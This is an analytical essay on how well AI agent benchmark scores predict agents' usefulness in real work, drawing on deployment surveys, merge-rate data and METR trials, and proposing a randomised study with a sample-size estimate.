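Public benchmarks played little part in these teams' decisions. Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a fixed set of tasks and expected answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. The other five built their own benchmarks. Teams chose models by trying them on their own work, and some kept an older model because a newer one broke their agent. A higher benchmark score did not help them if the rest of the system depended on how the old model behaved.

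Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not represent all deployed agents, especially those in use in late 2026. They show how organisations work around agents' weaknesses, but they didn't compare each system's success in use with a benchmark score. Their study therefore can't show whether an agent with a higher GAIA score does better research for an employee.

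Hua cites an experiment by Merali in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with different models. Each year of model progress cut the time they needed by about 8%. This suggests that model improvements help outside programming, but the researcher set the tasks, so the result doesn't show what happens when employees choose their own.

### Help that benchmarks leave out

Defenders of agents can fairly reply that benchmarks also leave out much of what makes agents useful, especially the user's answers and corrections. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time at first, and each round of feedback rescues half the remaining failures, its success rate is 80% after one round and 90% after two. (These figures are invented.)

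Feedback seems to matter in practice. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half of those merged needed human revision first. A benchmark would have counted many of these first attempts as failures, even though developers found them worth finishing.

People also learn which jobs suit an agent. Opus 4.8's merge rate in July and August was 91.7%, well above its 69.2% score on SWE-bench Pro. The developers chose easier work, corrected the results and usually approved them themselves, so the gap doesn't show that the benchmark is wrong. But the benchmark score would have been far too low as an estimate of the share of delegated jobs that ended in merged code.

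Agents can also make larger projects practical. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public repository for Codex and used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write each merged change without AI. By the models' estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of the days they contributed. The estimates could be wrong, and OpenAI's engineers know these tools unusually well. Still, a benchmark that scores one agent on one task can't measure the gain from a person directing several agents at once.

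This help takes someone's time, so it can make a low-scoring agent useful only when that time is worth less than the work it salvages. In METR's first trial, developers could give the AI feedback, retry or ignore it, but they still worked more slowly. Newer evidence is more favourable, but the models were better and the people had more practice, and no study has separated the two effects.

### The missing study

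Each study lacks something needed to test whether benchmark scores predict performance in use. METR's trials randomised the tasks but compared work with AI to work without it, rather than comparing models with different scores. Hua compared models with different scores, but on an outcome that had little room to improve. The AIDev studies compared agents, but they did not randomise the work and usually lacked information about which model each agent used.

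A direct test would start by running perhaps a dozen agents several times each on the same benchmark. They should range from weak to strong, because the leaders' scores alone would cover too narrow a range. Each agent would keep the same model, scaffold and settings throughout the study.

Developers would then list their real tasks in advance, including some they would normally keep for themselves. A computer would randomly assign each task to one of the agents and, where possible, hide the model's name. Nobody would have to work without AI, which avoids METR's main problem. Some tasks would allow only one attempt, as in the benchmark, and others would allow normal conversation and corrections. The difference in success between these two groups of tasks would show how much of an agent's success in use comes from the person.

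The researchers would record the developer's total time, including review and repairs. A colleague who doesn't know which agent did the work would decide whether it was acceptable, and the researchers would check months later whether it had caused problems. They could then estimate:

result in use = difficulty of the task + *b* × benchmark score + chance

If *b* is close to zero, the benchmark score doesn't help predict the result. Random assignment makes the estimate of *b* meaningful because strong and weak agents would get equally difficult work on average.

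The number of agents limits precision as much as the number of tasks does. With only six agents, even a rank correlation of 0.8 between benchmark scores and results would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Small differences between agents also take many tasks to detect. Distinguishing a 75% success rate from 70% would take about 1,250 tasks per agent, while distinguishing it from 60% would take about 150. Testing a dozen agents on 150 tasks each would take 1,800 tasks, a little more than twice as many as in METR's second trial.

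The same design would work for GAIA and AgentBench. Employees would submit questions they need answered from the web or a company database, and a colleague would check each answer and its sources before anyone relied on it.
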